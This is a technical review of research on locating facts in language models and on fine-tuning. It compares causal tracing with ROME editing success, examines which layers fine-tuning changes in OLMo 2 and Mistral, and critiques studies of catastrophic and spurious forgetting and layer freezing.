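That comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the same comparison for each fact separately. They selected 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. Many of these facts had their strongest traces in layers such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside layers 4 to 9, which editing methods usually change in GPT-J.

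For each fact, the researchers applied ROME at nine different layers and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

**Rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)**

Facts with a strong trace at a layer were generally not easier to change there, which is evidence against using tracing to choose where to edit. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice in GPT-J, the correlation between trace strength and the rewrite score (a measure of edit success) was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

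The 94.7% is less informative than it seems, because most of the variation probably comes from the last layer, where ROME is bound to fail. ROME works by changing the hidden state at the subject's last token, and after the final MLP there is no attention layer left to carry that change to other positions. At every other layer, ROME's average score was above 96%, so there was little variation for tracing to predict.

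Other parts of the study answer this objection. The results held when Hase's group scored edits by how well they carried over to rewordings or how little they disturbed neighbouring subjects. They also tried four further editing tasks, partly to bring editing closer to what tracing measures. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the tasks were:

| Task | Input | Aim of the edit |
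| --- | --- | --- |
| Error injection (the original task) | Normal prompt | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Normal prompt | Bring out the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact erasure | Normal prompt | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal prompt | Make "Spain" even more likely |
| Fact forcing | Prompt with a noisy subject | Make "Spain" more likely |

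The researchers combined these tasks with four editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers with a limit on how far each weight could move. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The clearest link appeared when they fine-tuned for fact forcing, where tracing added about 3 points, but this task copies the tracing experiment almost exactly and has little practical use. Surprisingly, tracing did not help with erasure, even though deleting a fact would seem to depend on where it is.

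### Where information passes and where an edit can override it

Both studies can be right. Suppose editing works best at layer 6 for every fact, while the traces of individual facts peak anywhere from layer 2 to layer 10. The average trace may still peak around layer 6 and so seem to predict the best layer to edit, even though an individual fact's trace doesn't help predict it.

Tracing and editing also measure different things. Tracing finds hidden states that carry the information in an unmodified model, while editing tests whether new weights can change the result. Since layers add their outputs to the residual stream, a layer can change an answer that it had no part in producing. For example, if layers 4 to 8 each add 1 to the score for "Seattle", its total is 5. An edit that makes layer 12 add 8 to the score for "Paris" would change the answer to "Paris", even if layer 12 previously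 added nothing to either score and restoring it in a tracing experiment would have had no effect.

Hase and colleagues proposed as an explanation that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to. They found this surprising because earlier work suggested that swapping a transformer's layers does great damage. It is less surprising in light of later experiments, in which Sun and colleagues shuffled the middle layers of Llama 2 and the model kept much of its ability. Meng's group had already conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact equally well, so the two groups disagree less than it first appears. If that conjecture is right, tracing can help to find a suitable region, but there is no reason to expect the best layer within it to differ from fact to fact.

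### Several paths to one fact

A study of individual neurons, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), supports the idea that different layers can supply the same information. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens from the Claude experiments to interpret these vectors. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

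When the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. If a vector for "Paris" means much the same at layer 10 as at layer 20, a weight change at either layer could add it. But the edited layer also has to detect the subject, and layers may not do this equally well even if they share an output format.

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, and the model recalls the fact through several paths. Similarly, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that several independent mechanisms each contribute to the right answer. If a model recalls a fact through several paths, damaging the place with the strongest trace may not erase the fact.

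Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for such paths at the level of whole layers. They first copied the subject's hidden state from one layer into all later layers to stop any further processing of the subject. On average, Llama 3.1 8B could still answer if they did this after about its first six layers, and Qwen3 8B after about its first nine. They then searched for layers among these that they could bypass, giving each bypassed layer a hidden state from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates instead of Angela Merkel. On average, Llama needed about five of its first six layers and Qwen about seven of its first nine. Recalling a fact thus takes several layers, but "non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than Llama, because the search skipped at least one layer for 78.6% of the facts in Qwen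 and only 33.1% in Llama.

When Hochman's group continued the search deeper into the network, they found a second sufficient set of layers for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. They don't know whether the models normally use these alternatives. Where the alternatives ended also depended on the method. In Llama, the end moved from about layer 14 to layer 18 when the researchers changed what the bypassed layers received. The experiment therefore shows that the models have spare capacity, but it doesn't reliably show which layers provide it.

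Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds when it changes a step that the computation needs, whether or not the edited layer stores the fact, but they made no edits to test this. ROME's success at nearly every layer of GPT-J seems to fit Hase's explanation better, because if edits had to change a necessary step, they should fail more often at layers without one.

### How researchers choose layers to edit now

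Causal tracing is still a common way to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) reports a peak at layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B and uses tracing to choose a range of neighbouring layers to edit. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) edits different layers for different forms of the same rule. In GPT-J, traces for formulas and verbal descriptions peaked at layers 2 to 4, and traces for worked instances peaked at layers 13 to 15. Dividing the edits this way may be reasonable, but the traces alone don't show that these are the best layers to change.

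A trace can also move when only the wording changes. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris appeared at layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the sentence. The paper gives only a few such examples, but if they are typical, tracing a single prompt can't locate a fact to within one layer.

How well tracing predicts editing success also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the two in models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. Across groups of layers, the rank correlation between tracing and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, the traces weakened after the early-to-middle layers, while editing kept working over a much wider range of layers.

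Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, compared editing every fact at the same layer with choosing the best layer for each fact afterwards. They tried every layer in GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, and in most cases the best fixed layer did nearly as well as individual choices. For one set of facts, the accuracy of new answers in GPT-2 XL was 98.7% with a fixed layer and 100% with individual choices. The best layers were similar across sets of facts, but their position varied between models, so a good layer in one model is a poor guide to another.

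To avoid testing every layer, Datta's group used gradients, which show how each weight would have to change to make an answer more likely. For each layer L, they multiplied the gradient for the old answer by the gradient for the new one and added the results over a set of practice facts:

**Score(L) = Σ gradient(old answer, L) · gradient(new answer, L)**

They then edited the layer with the highest score. On a set of biographical texts, this gave GPT-2 XL an accuracy of 74.8%, compared with 68.9% for the layer chosen by tracing. Trying every layer gave 82.6%, but the researchers chose that layer using the test texts, which favors this result. Tracing still did better than choosing layers at random, which is consistent with it finding a useful region.

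The best layer for inserting a fact is not always the best for preserving others. With another editing method on the same biographies, editing the gradient-chosen layer raised accuracy from 82.6% to 84.3% but lowered the score for leaving unrelated knowledge intact from 38.9% to 27.9%. Datta and colleagues also cite *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) as evidence that tracing scores poorly predict how much an edit distorts a model's representations of other things.

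The depth of an edit may matter more when the model has to use the new fact as one step in a chain of reasoning. Suppose an edit in an early layer gives France a new capital, and the question asks for the capital of the country where the Louvre is. The model may not work out "France" until after that layer, in which case the edit won't affect the answer. *CaKE* (2025) describes an editor, IFMET, that changes later layers as well as early ones to improve such reasoning.

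### From editing to fine-tuning

A map of which layers carry which information can therefore suggest which layers to train, but one still has to train them and measure both the new ability and the old ones. Likewise, even if the middle layers carry most of the meaning, training only those layers may not be the best way to change or protect it. The evidence from editing applies only partly to fine-tuning, because ROME makes one calculated change to one fact, while fine-tuning usually adjusts many weights over thousands of examples. The experiments in which Hase's group fine-tuned one or five layers are closer to ordinary fine-tuning, and tracing was of little help there either.

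Training only one layer can still damage other facts. Meng's group also tried ordinary fine-tuning on a single layer of GPT-J. The model learned every new fact, but the share of neighbouring subjects for which it preferred the right answer fell from 83.0% to 10.3%. With a limit on how far each weight could move, this share was 78.6%, but success on rewordings of the new fact was only 47.9%, compared with 96.6% without the limit. Forgetting thus depends heavily on how the weights change, so a plan that specifies only which layers to freeze is incomplete.

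A wrong answer after training also doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Unmodified models can fail to recall stored facts too. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Key*, took hidden states from one model, rotated and rescaled them, and put them into another. This recovered 18% of the facts that the second model stored but had failed to recall. The model seems to have missed those facts because of the hidden state it used to look them up, so changing the weights that store them would have been the wrong fix.

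## OLMo 2 and Mistral: which layers fine-tuning changes

ROME and similar methods change weights in a layer the researchers choose. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in the network, so researchers compare the model before and after training to find where it changed. The largest changes are often in the late layers. But a layer can change a lot without the model losing any ability, so these changes aren't enough to conclude, as some do, that most forgetting happens there too.

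### Earlier findings in BERT and image networks

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT separately on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), finding the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD), and working out which word each word depends on (dependency parsing). They compared each layer before and after fine-tuning using a method related to CKA. For 5,000 tokens, they calculated the similarity between every pair in the original model and in the fine-tuned one, then correlated the two sets of similarities.

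The early layers hardly changed. After training on MNLI, even the second-to-last layer scored 0.84. The SQuAD model resembled the original up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply, while the parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5. How far back the changes reach therefore depends on the task, and here they reached furthest for parsing, the task most concerned with grammar.

Merchant's group also repeated the edge-probing tests on the fine-tuned models. The largest loss on any of the eight tasks was 2.9 points, for semantic roles after fine-tuning on SQuAD. A BERT with random weights scored 15 points below the original on the same task. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning caused no catastrophic forgetting of linguistic information. But their probes test whether information can be read from the hidden states, not whether BERT could still predict masked words as well as before.

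The MNLI and SQuAD models' hidden states changed much less for Wikipedia sentences than for text like their fine-tuning examples. Measuring change only on text like the fine-tuning examples may therefore overestimate how much the model's handling of other text has changed. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) likewise found that fine-tuning moves examples with different labels apart but largely preserves their original arrangement.

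Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied forgetting itself in three kinds of image-recognition network. They trained each network on five categories of image and then on five others, after which it did worse on the first five. The late layers had changed most, as measured by CKA. The researchers then reset a block of layers to its weights from before the second round of training. Resetting late layers recovered clearly more of the lost accuracy than resetting the same number of early ones.

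This reset test is much better evidence than a similarity score, because it shows that undoing the change in the late layers undoes some of the forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues also examined two common remedies, mixing old examples into the new training and penalising changes to the weights. Both worked mainly by keeping the late layers stable. A third method prevented forgetting while allowing arbitrarily large changes in the late layers, so even in these networks a large late change did not have to cause forgetting.

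### The largest changes in OLMo 2

Zhao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. They chose these models to study supervised fine-tuning alone. Most developers follow it with training on human preferences, which would make the comparison harder to interpret.

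The researchers ran texts from seven benchmarks through the base and fine-tuned versions and compared the hidden states. In the 64-layer OLMo 2 32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 until about layer 56, or 88% of the depth, and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The drop is sharp relative to earlier layers, but the hidden states are still very similar at 0.94.

Some decline towards the output is unavoidable, because a late hidden state includes the changes to what every earlier layer added. If each layer's contribution changed by the same amount in an unrelated direction, the total change would grow with the square root of the number of layers, doubling between layer 16 and layer 64. That growth is gradual, so the sudden drop after layer 56 suggests that the last few layers change more than the others.

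The average hidden state moved by less than 1 unit through most of the 32B model and by more than 12 at the end. CKA does not measure this movement, because it subtracts the average before making comparisons. If fine-tuning shifts all hidden states in the same direction, perhaps towards the style of a helpful answer, the texts keep their positions relative to one another. Distances also tend to be larger near the output, where hidden states become much larger in both versions of the model. The jump in distance therefore exaggerates how much the model has reorganised its representations.

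To measure weight changes, Zhao's group fine-tuned the models on a separate dataset. For each layer they combined the changes in the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output):

**Change = √(‖ΔQ‖² + ‖ΔK‖² + ‖ΔV‖² + ‖ΔO‖²)**

In the 13B model, the result was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily after the midpoint and passed 0.10 in the last layer. The formula leaves out the MLPs, which hold most of a layer's weights and are where Meng's group located factual recall. If the MLPs changed most in the middle layers, this measurement would not show it.

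The researchers suggest that late layers change most because the training signal starts at the output and weakens as it travels back through the network. Merchant's group had suggested the same for BERT. This may be part of the explanation. But Adam, the most common training method for language models, divides each weight's signal by its recent typical size, so a layer with a signal ten times weaker can still take steps of about the same length. How consistently the signal points in one direction would then matter more than its strength.

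The number format used in training can also distort such measurements. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) traced a report that reinforcement learning changes only a few of a model's weights to bfloat16, a low-precision number format. In bfloat16, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so an update of 0.00001 is lost. When they trained with a more precise format, the models performed just as well, but the updates were no longer limited to a few weights. A layer that seems unchanged may therefore have received updates that were too small to store.

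Zhao and colleagues also tested next-token predictions taken directly from each layer. In the 32B model, accuracy on text from MMLU stayed below 5% for the first 50 layers, rose above 60% within the last 14, and fell to 52% at the final layer. The rise mostly shows where models like this convert their hidden states into the output format, since predictions from intermediate layers also tend to become accurate late in models that have not been fine-tuned. Zhao and colleagues instead interpret it as the emergence of the new task's abilities.

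The layers that change most may also contribute little to the improvement. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models and compared weight changes with changes in accuracy. The correlation was strongest at about 60% of the model's depth, which is also roughly where the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states began to differ from that of the original models. This correlation doesn't prove that the changes at that depth caused the better scores, but it doesn't support the idea that the largest changes are the important ones.

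### Swapping layers between the two versions

Zhao and colleagues describe the late layers as "the primary locus of catastrophic forgetting", where new information overwrites old. They believe the middle layers instead combine the two. They swapped corresponding blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned models and ran the mixed models on benchmarks. This experiment could have tested their view in much the same way as the reset test on image networks.

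In their example, which uses the output step of the base OLMo 2 13B, replacing the first 20% of the layers lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.001, replacing the last 20% lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. These differences would amount to one, two and three questions in a sample of 1,000, the size the group used for some of its other measurements.

Even with the full MMLU test of 14,042 questions, they would probably be too small to interpret. Suppose a swap changes whether the model is right on 5% of the questions, with gains and losses equally likely. For n questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is then

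**√(0.05 / n)**

This gives a standard error of 0.007 for 1,000 questions and 0.0019 for the full test. Researchers usually want a difference of at least two standard errors, but the largest effect here is only about 1.6, even on the full test. It would reach two only if the swap affected fewer than about 3% of the questions.

The researchers say that the trend is consistent across datasets and models, which would be evidence for it if the individual differences were independent. They acknowledge that the effects are small, and suggest that the base and fine-tuned models differ too little for swapping layers to matter. That is plausible, but it undermines the claim about forgetting, because if swapping a fifth of the layers makes almost no difference to the scores, there is little forgetting for this experiment to locate.

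A proper test would need a model that has clearly forgotten something, such as a set of questions it used to answer correctly and now gets wrong. One could then restore the original weights in one block at a time and measure how many of the old answers return and how much of the new ability disappears. Restoring all the layers would bring back every old answer but remove the new ability, so recovering old answers means little if the model loses the new ability too.

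### Training one segment at a time

The researchers divided each model into five equal segments, attached LoRA's trainable additions to only some of them, and tested the models on GSM8K, the school-maths benchmark. They wrote each choice of segments as five digits, with 1 for a trained segment and 0 for an untrained one.

The paper's labels for these codes conflict. The main text calls 10000 the "bottom" segment and 00001 the "top" one, and says that training 00001 changes only the output mapping. An appendix calls 10000 the "top" and 00001 the "tail". Both descriptions make sense if the digits run from input to output, so that 10000 means the first 20% of the layers. But then 01000, which the main text calls "upper-middle", covers 20 to 40% of the depth, in the earlier half of the model. On this reading, the GSM8K results were:

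| Model | All layers trained | Best choice reported | Depth of that choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% | 37.5% | 20–40% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 27% | 30% | 20–80% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 29% | 32% | 20–60% |

Training only the first segment gave 22% in the 13B model and 25% in the 32B model. In the 1B model, training only the last segment gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for training all layers. The abstract gives the gain in the 7B model as 10.2%, but the difference between 37.5% and 28% is 9.5 percentage points.

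Zhao's group chose the best segments by their scores, which tends to overstate their advantage, and the best range differs from model to model. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a model that solves 30% of them has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If ten setups were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would score about 2 points above the average by luck. A 3-point advantage in the 13B or 32B model could therefore be mostly luck, but the 9.5-point advantage in the 7B model is too large to explain this way, though results could still vary between training runs. Choosing the segments on one set of problems and testing them on another would remove the selection bias.

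In the comparison with full-layer LoRA, width differs as well as depth. The researchers kept the number of trained weights roughly constant, so additions confined to one segment must be wider than additions spread over all five, and the advantage might partly come from that width. Comparing single segments with one another avoids this problem, and the early and late segments still did badly in that comparison.

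The 7B model's best score was also higher than those of the 13B and 32B models, which is odd because larger models are usually better at school maths. Something other than mathematical ability, such as the answer format or the training settings, may have limited the scores. If so, the best layers to train might be different in a setup where the larger models do well.

The researchers checked the pattern with finer divisions of the 13B model, using ToxiGen, a benchmark about recognising hateful statements. With ten segments, accuracy was highest when they trained the fifth and lowest when they trained the last:

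| Segment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Accuracy (%)** | 45.0 | 45.9 | 46.9 | 47.6 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 45.0 | 42.2 | 39.7 | 38.2 |

They conclude that layers from 20 to 80% of the depth form a broad, stable region. The table supports a narrower range, because segment 7 did no better than segment 1, and segment 8, which covers 70 to 80%, did worse than segment 1. ToxiGen usually has two possible answers, hateful or not. If the researchers used this version, every score in the table is below the 50% expected from guessing, and the differences are hard to interpret.

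### How much did the models forget?

None of these scores measures forgetting, because they show how well a model does after training and not what it lost. To measure what remained of the original training, Zhao and colleagues used perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probabilities to the actual words of a text. A perplexity of 14.5 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 14.5 equally likely tokens. They tested the 13B model on IFEval and MT-Bench, two sets of instructions for chatbots:

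| Layers trained | IFEval | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 14.53 | 13.58 |
| First 20% | 14.61 | 13.63 |
| 40–80% | 14.54 | 13.60 |
| Last 20% | 14.65 | 13.72 |
| All | 14.70 | 13.76 |

On both benchmarks, training the last segment raised perplexity more than training the first, and training two middle segments hardly raised it at all, which fits the group's claim. But all the changes are very small. On IFEval, perplexity was 1.1% higher after training all layers than after training only the middle ones, which corresponds to a drop in the typical probability of the right token from 6.88% to 6.80%. The researchers say that middle-layer training "effectively mitigates the catastrophic forgetting" of full-layer LoRA, but a rise of about 1% in perplexity is too small to call catastrophic.

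Perplexity on these texts is also a doubtful measure of forgetting. IFEval and MT-Bench consist mainly of requests, such as for an essay with a minimum number of words. A model that predicts the wording of such requests well may still have forgotten how to write code or who wrote a certain book. A model might also get worse at predicting requests because it has learned a different format, without losing any knowledge. Counting the questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning and wrongly after, as Harmon's group did, would measure forgetting more directly.

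The table also doesn't include how much each version learned. A model that learned nothing would have the same perplexity as the base model and appear to forget the least. Showing that training the middle layers protects earlier abilities would require comparing versions that do equally well on the new task. The best GSM8K result for the 13B model came from training the layers between 20 and 80% of the depth, while the retention test used those between 40 and 80%, so the two results come from different setups.

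### Why a changed layer need not forget

Ramasesh and colleagues worked out a simple case in which one can calculate when a change to the last layer causes forgetting. They assumed that all the earlier layers stay fixed, so each image x always produces the same feature vector g(x), and only the last layer's weights change. If x is an old image and x′ stands for each new training image in turn, one training step changes the network's score for x by

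**Δf(x) = −η Σ (g(x) · g(x′)) · L′(x′)**

Here η is the step size, and L′(x′) is how fast the new image's loss changes with its score. If the old image's feature vector is at right angles to those of all the new images, the dot products are zero and the old image's score doesn't change, however far the weights move.

Suppose the last layer has two weights, (2, 0), and multiplies them by an image's features to get a score. An old image with features (1, 0) scores 2. If all the new images have features (0, 1), training can change only the second weight. It might change the weights to (2, 50), a change of length 50, but the old image would still score 2, so this causes no forgetting. If the new images have features (1, 0), like the old image, training might change the weights to (−1, 0). That change has a length of only 3, but it would lower the old image's score to −1, which could reverse the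 answer and make the network forget what it knew.

In this model, forgetting occurs only when the two tasks share features but use them differently. If the tasks are identical, the second round of training only reinforces the first. Ramasesh's group therefore predicted that forgetting would be worst between tasks of intermediate similarity, and confirmed this by gradually blending one set of images into another. A network forgot less when they trained it from the start to treat unfamiliar images as a separate category. This explanation doesn't involve depth. Conflicts are likely in late layers, which are closest to the output, but whether they occur depends on the old and new data.

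Layers can also change together in ways that leave a language model's output the same. For example, one layer could rotate its hidden states while every later layer rotates the matrices that read them to match. Comparing the weights would show a large difference, while CKA would correctly show none. But CKA could stay above 0.98 while a model forgot something important, because a concept that takes up a small share of a hidden state can decide the answer, as in Claude's J-space.

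### Forgetting and the shift in outputs

A measure of the model's outputs may predict forgetting better than changes to its weights and hidden states do. Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. When both methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed a similar trade-off between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities under supervised fine-tuning.

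They found that forgetting depended closely on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from those of the original. They measured the distance with KL divergence, where p₀(y) is the original model's probability for answer y and p(y) is the new model's:

**Shift = average over new-task questions of Σ p₀(y) · ln(p₀(y) / p(y))**

Two equally accurate models can have very different shifts. Suppose a question has two correct answers and the original model gives each a probability of 0.5. A new model that keeps these probabilities has a shift of 0. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 is just as accurate, but its shift is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61. Supervised fine-tuning can push a model towards one answer in this way. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives and tends to stay closer to them.

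To compare many possible predictors of forgetting, the researchers used a small network with three layers. They first trained it to recognise clothing and to tell even from odd digits, where any even digit counted as the right answer for an even one. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at clothing. For each measure, they fitted a curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

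| Measure of change | R² |
| --- | --- |
| Shift in outputs on the new task (the formula above) | 0.96 |
| The same with the two models exchanged | 0.93 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Hidden states, squared differences (L2) | 0.55 |
| Hidden states, absolute differences (L1) | 0.52 |
| Weights, absolute differences (L1) | 0.34 |

Weight and hidden-state changes were also related to forgetting, but much more weakly. Large weight changes sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes did. The same amount of hidden-state change went with different amounts of forgetting under the two training methods.

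This comparison comes only from the small network. In the language models, the output shift predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71, which is strong but leaves more of the variation unexplained than in the small network. The researchers attribute the rest to noise in their measurements. A three-layer network also can't show whether the change in a single layer, say at 90% of the depth, would predict forgetting better than the other measures.

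Another experiment gives better evidence that the output shift matters. Longer or more aggressive training would increase both the shift and the forgetting, so the two could be related without one causing the other. Shenfeld's group therefore calculated which correct answers to the digit task would shift the network's outputs least, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a network trained with reinforcement learning also matched that network's results. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore comes from the answers the model ends up giving, not from the training method itself.

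In the language model, hidden states did reflect the difference between the methods. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, a variant of CKA that compares only near neighbours put similarity to the original model at 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers present the lower figure as the internal counterpart of forgetting. This seems to conflict with their finding that hidden-state change predicts forgetting poorly, although a measure can separate two very different models and still fail to rank hundreds of similar ones. Their 0.56 is far below the 0.94 that Zhao's group found at the last layer of OLMo 2 32B, but the two groups used different measures, models and texts, so the gap doesn't show that OLMo 2 forgot less.

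We can't work out which layers to train from the output shift, because many different weight changes can produce the same answers. But we may be able to use it to judge a choice of layers. If training only the middle layers of OLMo 2 reaches the same accuracy with a smaller shift, it should also cause less forgetting. Zhao and colleagues did not report the shift, so their results don't show whether this happens.

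Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger shift on the new task damages old abilities, but they suggest that representations may interfere with each other or that the model's capacity may be limited. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* looks for the reason inside the same kind of model, Qwen 2.5 3B. It compares how much supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning degrade particular circuits, the groups of connected components that carry out a task. A circuit can run through many layers, so damage to it need not be concentrated at any one depth.

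## Freezing layers to prevent forgetting

A fine-tuned model that fails an old test may still have the knowledge it needs. If so, it makes sense to protect the layers that help the model apply its knowledge, which may not be the layers that store it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still have knowledge they appear to have forgotten. They concluded that freezing early layers (keeping their weights fixed during fine-tuning) prevents much of the drop in performance on old tasks.

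### A collapse in 150 steps

The researchers invented 200,000 people, each with a name and six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a small language model from scratch on short biographies of 100,000 of them. The model then learned to answer questions about people from this set, such as the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley. In this old task, it learned a question format but no new facts. The new task used the same kinds of question about 20,000 unfamiliar people, so the model had to learn the facts from the answers.

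Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps. To find out whether the facts were gone, the researchers took saved copies of the model, trained each copy on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The training half didn't contain the answers to the test half, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and even the final copy scored 96%, so the model had lost very few of the facts.

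Zheng and colleagues call this **spurious forgetting**, in which performance falls because the model loses "task alignment", the ability to apply its knowledge to a particular task. (This is unrelated to aligning an AI system's goals with human ones.) They write performance as the sum of task alignment and underlying knowledge, but a product seems to fit their result better, since a model that still had nearly all of its knowledge scored only 10%.

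The size of the new task mattered more to the collapse than the learning rate, which sets how large each training step is. With only 20 or 200 new people per task, the model forgot little. Dividing the learning rate by ten only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 1,000, so an unstable start to training doesn't explain it.

The group saw something similar when they trained Llama 3 8B on eight tasks in turn. Its score for judging the tone of statements about monetary policy started at 71%, fell to 0% after the fifth task and rose to 62% after the sixth, without any further training on that task. The test offers three choices, so a model that had only lost the knowledge should still get about a third right by guessing. The score of zero suggests that the model was answering in the wrong format.

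### The case for the early layers

To locate the problem, the researchers compared the directions in which training moved the weights. During the first 150 steps of the new task, the weights moved in nearly the same space of directions as during the old task, which fits the idea that these steps undo the earlier training. In the early layers and the token embeddings, later steps moved the weights almost at right angles to the first 150 steps. Shifts in the hidden states also seemed to start in the early layers and spread from there. But accuracy had collapsed before the early layers changed direction, so these measurements don't show that those layers caused the collapse.

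The paper also analyses a simplified network without attention, in which each layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds the result. If no layer's matrix is larger than δ and fine-tuning changes none of them by more than ε, then for small changes

**Shift in the final hidden state ≤ L · ε · (1 + δ)^(L−1) · ‖h(0)‖**

where L is the number of layers and h(0) is the input. Freezing half the layers halves this limit, but it doesn't matter which half. An early change passes through more layers that can enlarge it, while a late change acts on a hidden state that earlier layers have already enlarged. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that freezing late layers would help too if all layers changed in the same way. Their argument for the early ones rests on the right angles they measured there. Their proof that freezing early layers helps also leaves out any changes to the later layers,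 so it can't compare the two choices.

### What freezing gained and cost

The freezing experiment is better evidence. These are accuracies after training on the new people:

| Method | Old questions (%) | New questions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 13.5 | 99.9 |
| Reversing part of the weight change | 22.6 | 99.4 |
| Freezing seven early layers | 44.2 | 99.9 |
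| Replaying 20% of the old questions | 76.9 | 99.9 |
| Replaying 50% of the old questions | 80.6 | 99.9 |

Freezing recovered about a third of the lost accuracy without hurting performance on the new task. The researchers also froze the token embeddings. They stopped training once accuracy on the new questions passed 99%, because models with many frozen layers forgot more in the later stages of training. Freezing worked better than every other method that used no old data, but replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, recovered about twice as much accuracy.

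*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) offers another explanation for why freezing works. It proposes that task alignment mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, and that freezing early layers protects the model's representations while later layers adapt. It also proposes that fine-tuning only the output layers can restore the lost performance. If so, the needed information still reaches the end of the network, and the problem need not be in the early layers.

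Freezing helped less when a larger model had to learn new facts. Zheng and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B ten sets of 1,000 facts, one after another, and then tested it on all of them. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 62.5% accuracy. Freezing one layer after the first set raised this to 70.9%, but freezing three layers from the start lowered it to 53.8%, and freezing six lowered it to 51.5%.

The researchers' explanation is that a model with more frozen layers has less capacity to learn. Their results suggest that it also forgets faster. With six frozen layers, Llama still learned nearly all of each new set of facts, but after the second set it retained only 41% of the first, compared with 82% without freezing. Perhaps the unfrozen layers had to change more to learn the new facts and so overwrote more of the old ones. The frozen model also generalised worse. Immediately after learning the first set,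 it answered 73% of reworded questions correctly, compared with 97% for the unfrozen model.

### Small early shifts and large late ones

The layer that changes most is not necessarily the one where a given change does the most harm, so advice to freeze early layers may not contradict the argument for sparing late ones. That argument is based on the large changes in OLMo 2's late layers and the reset test on image networks.

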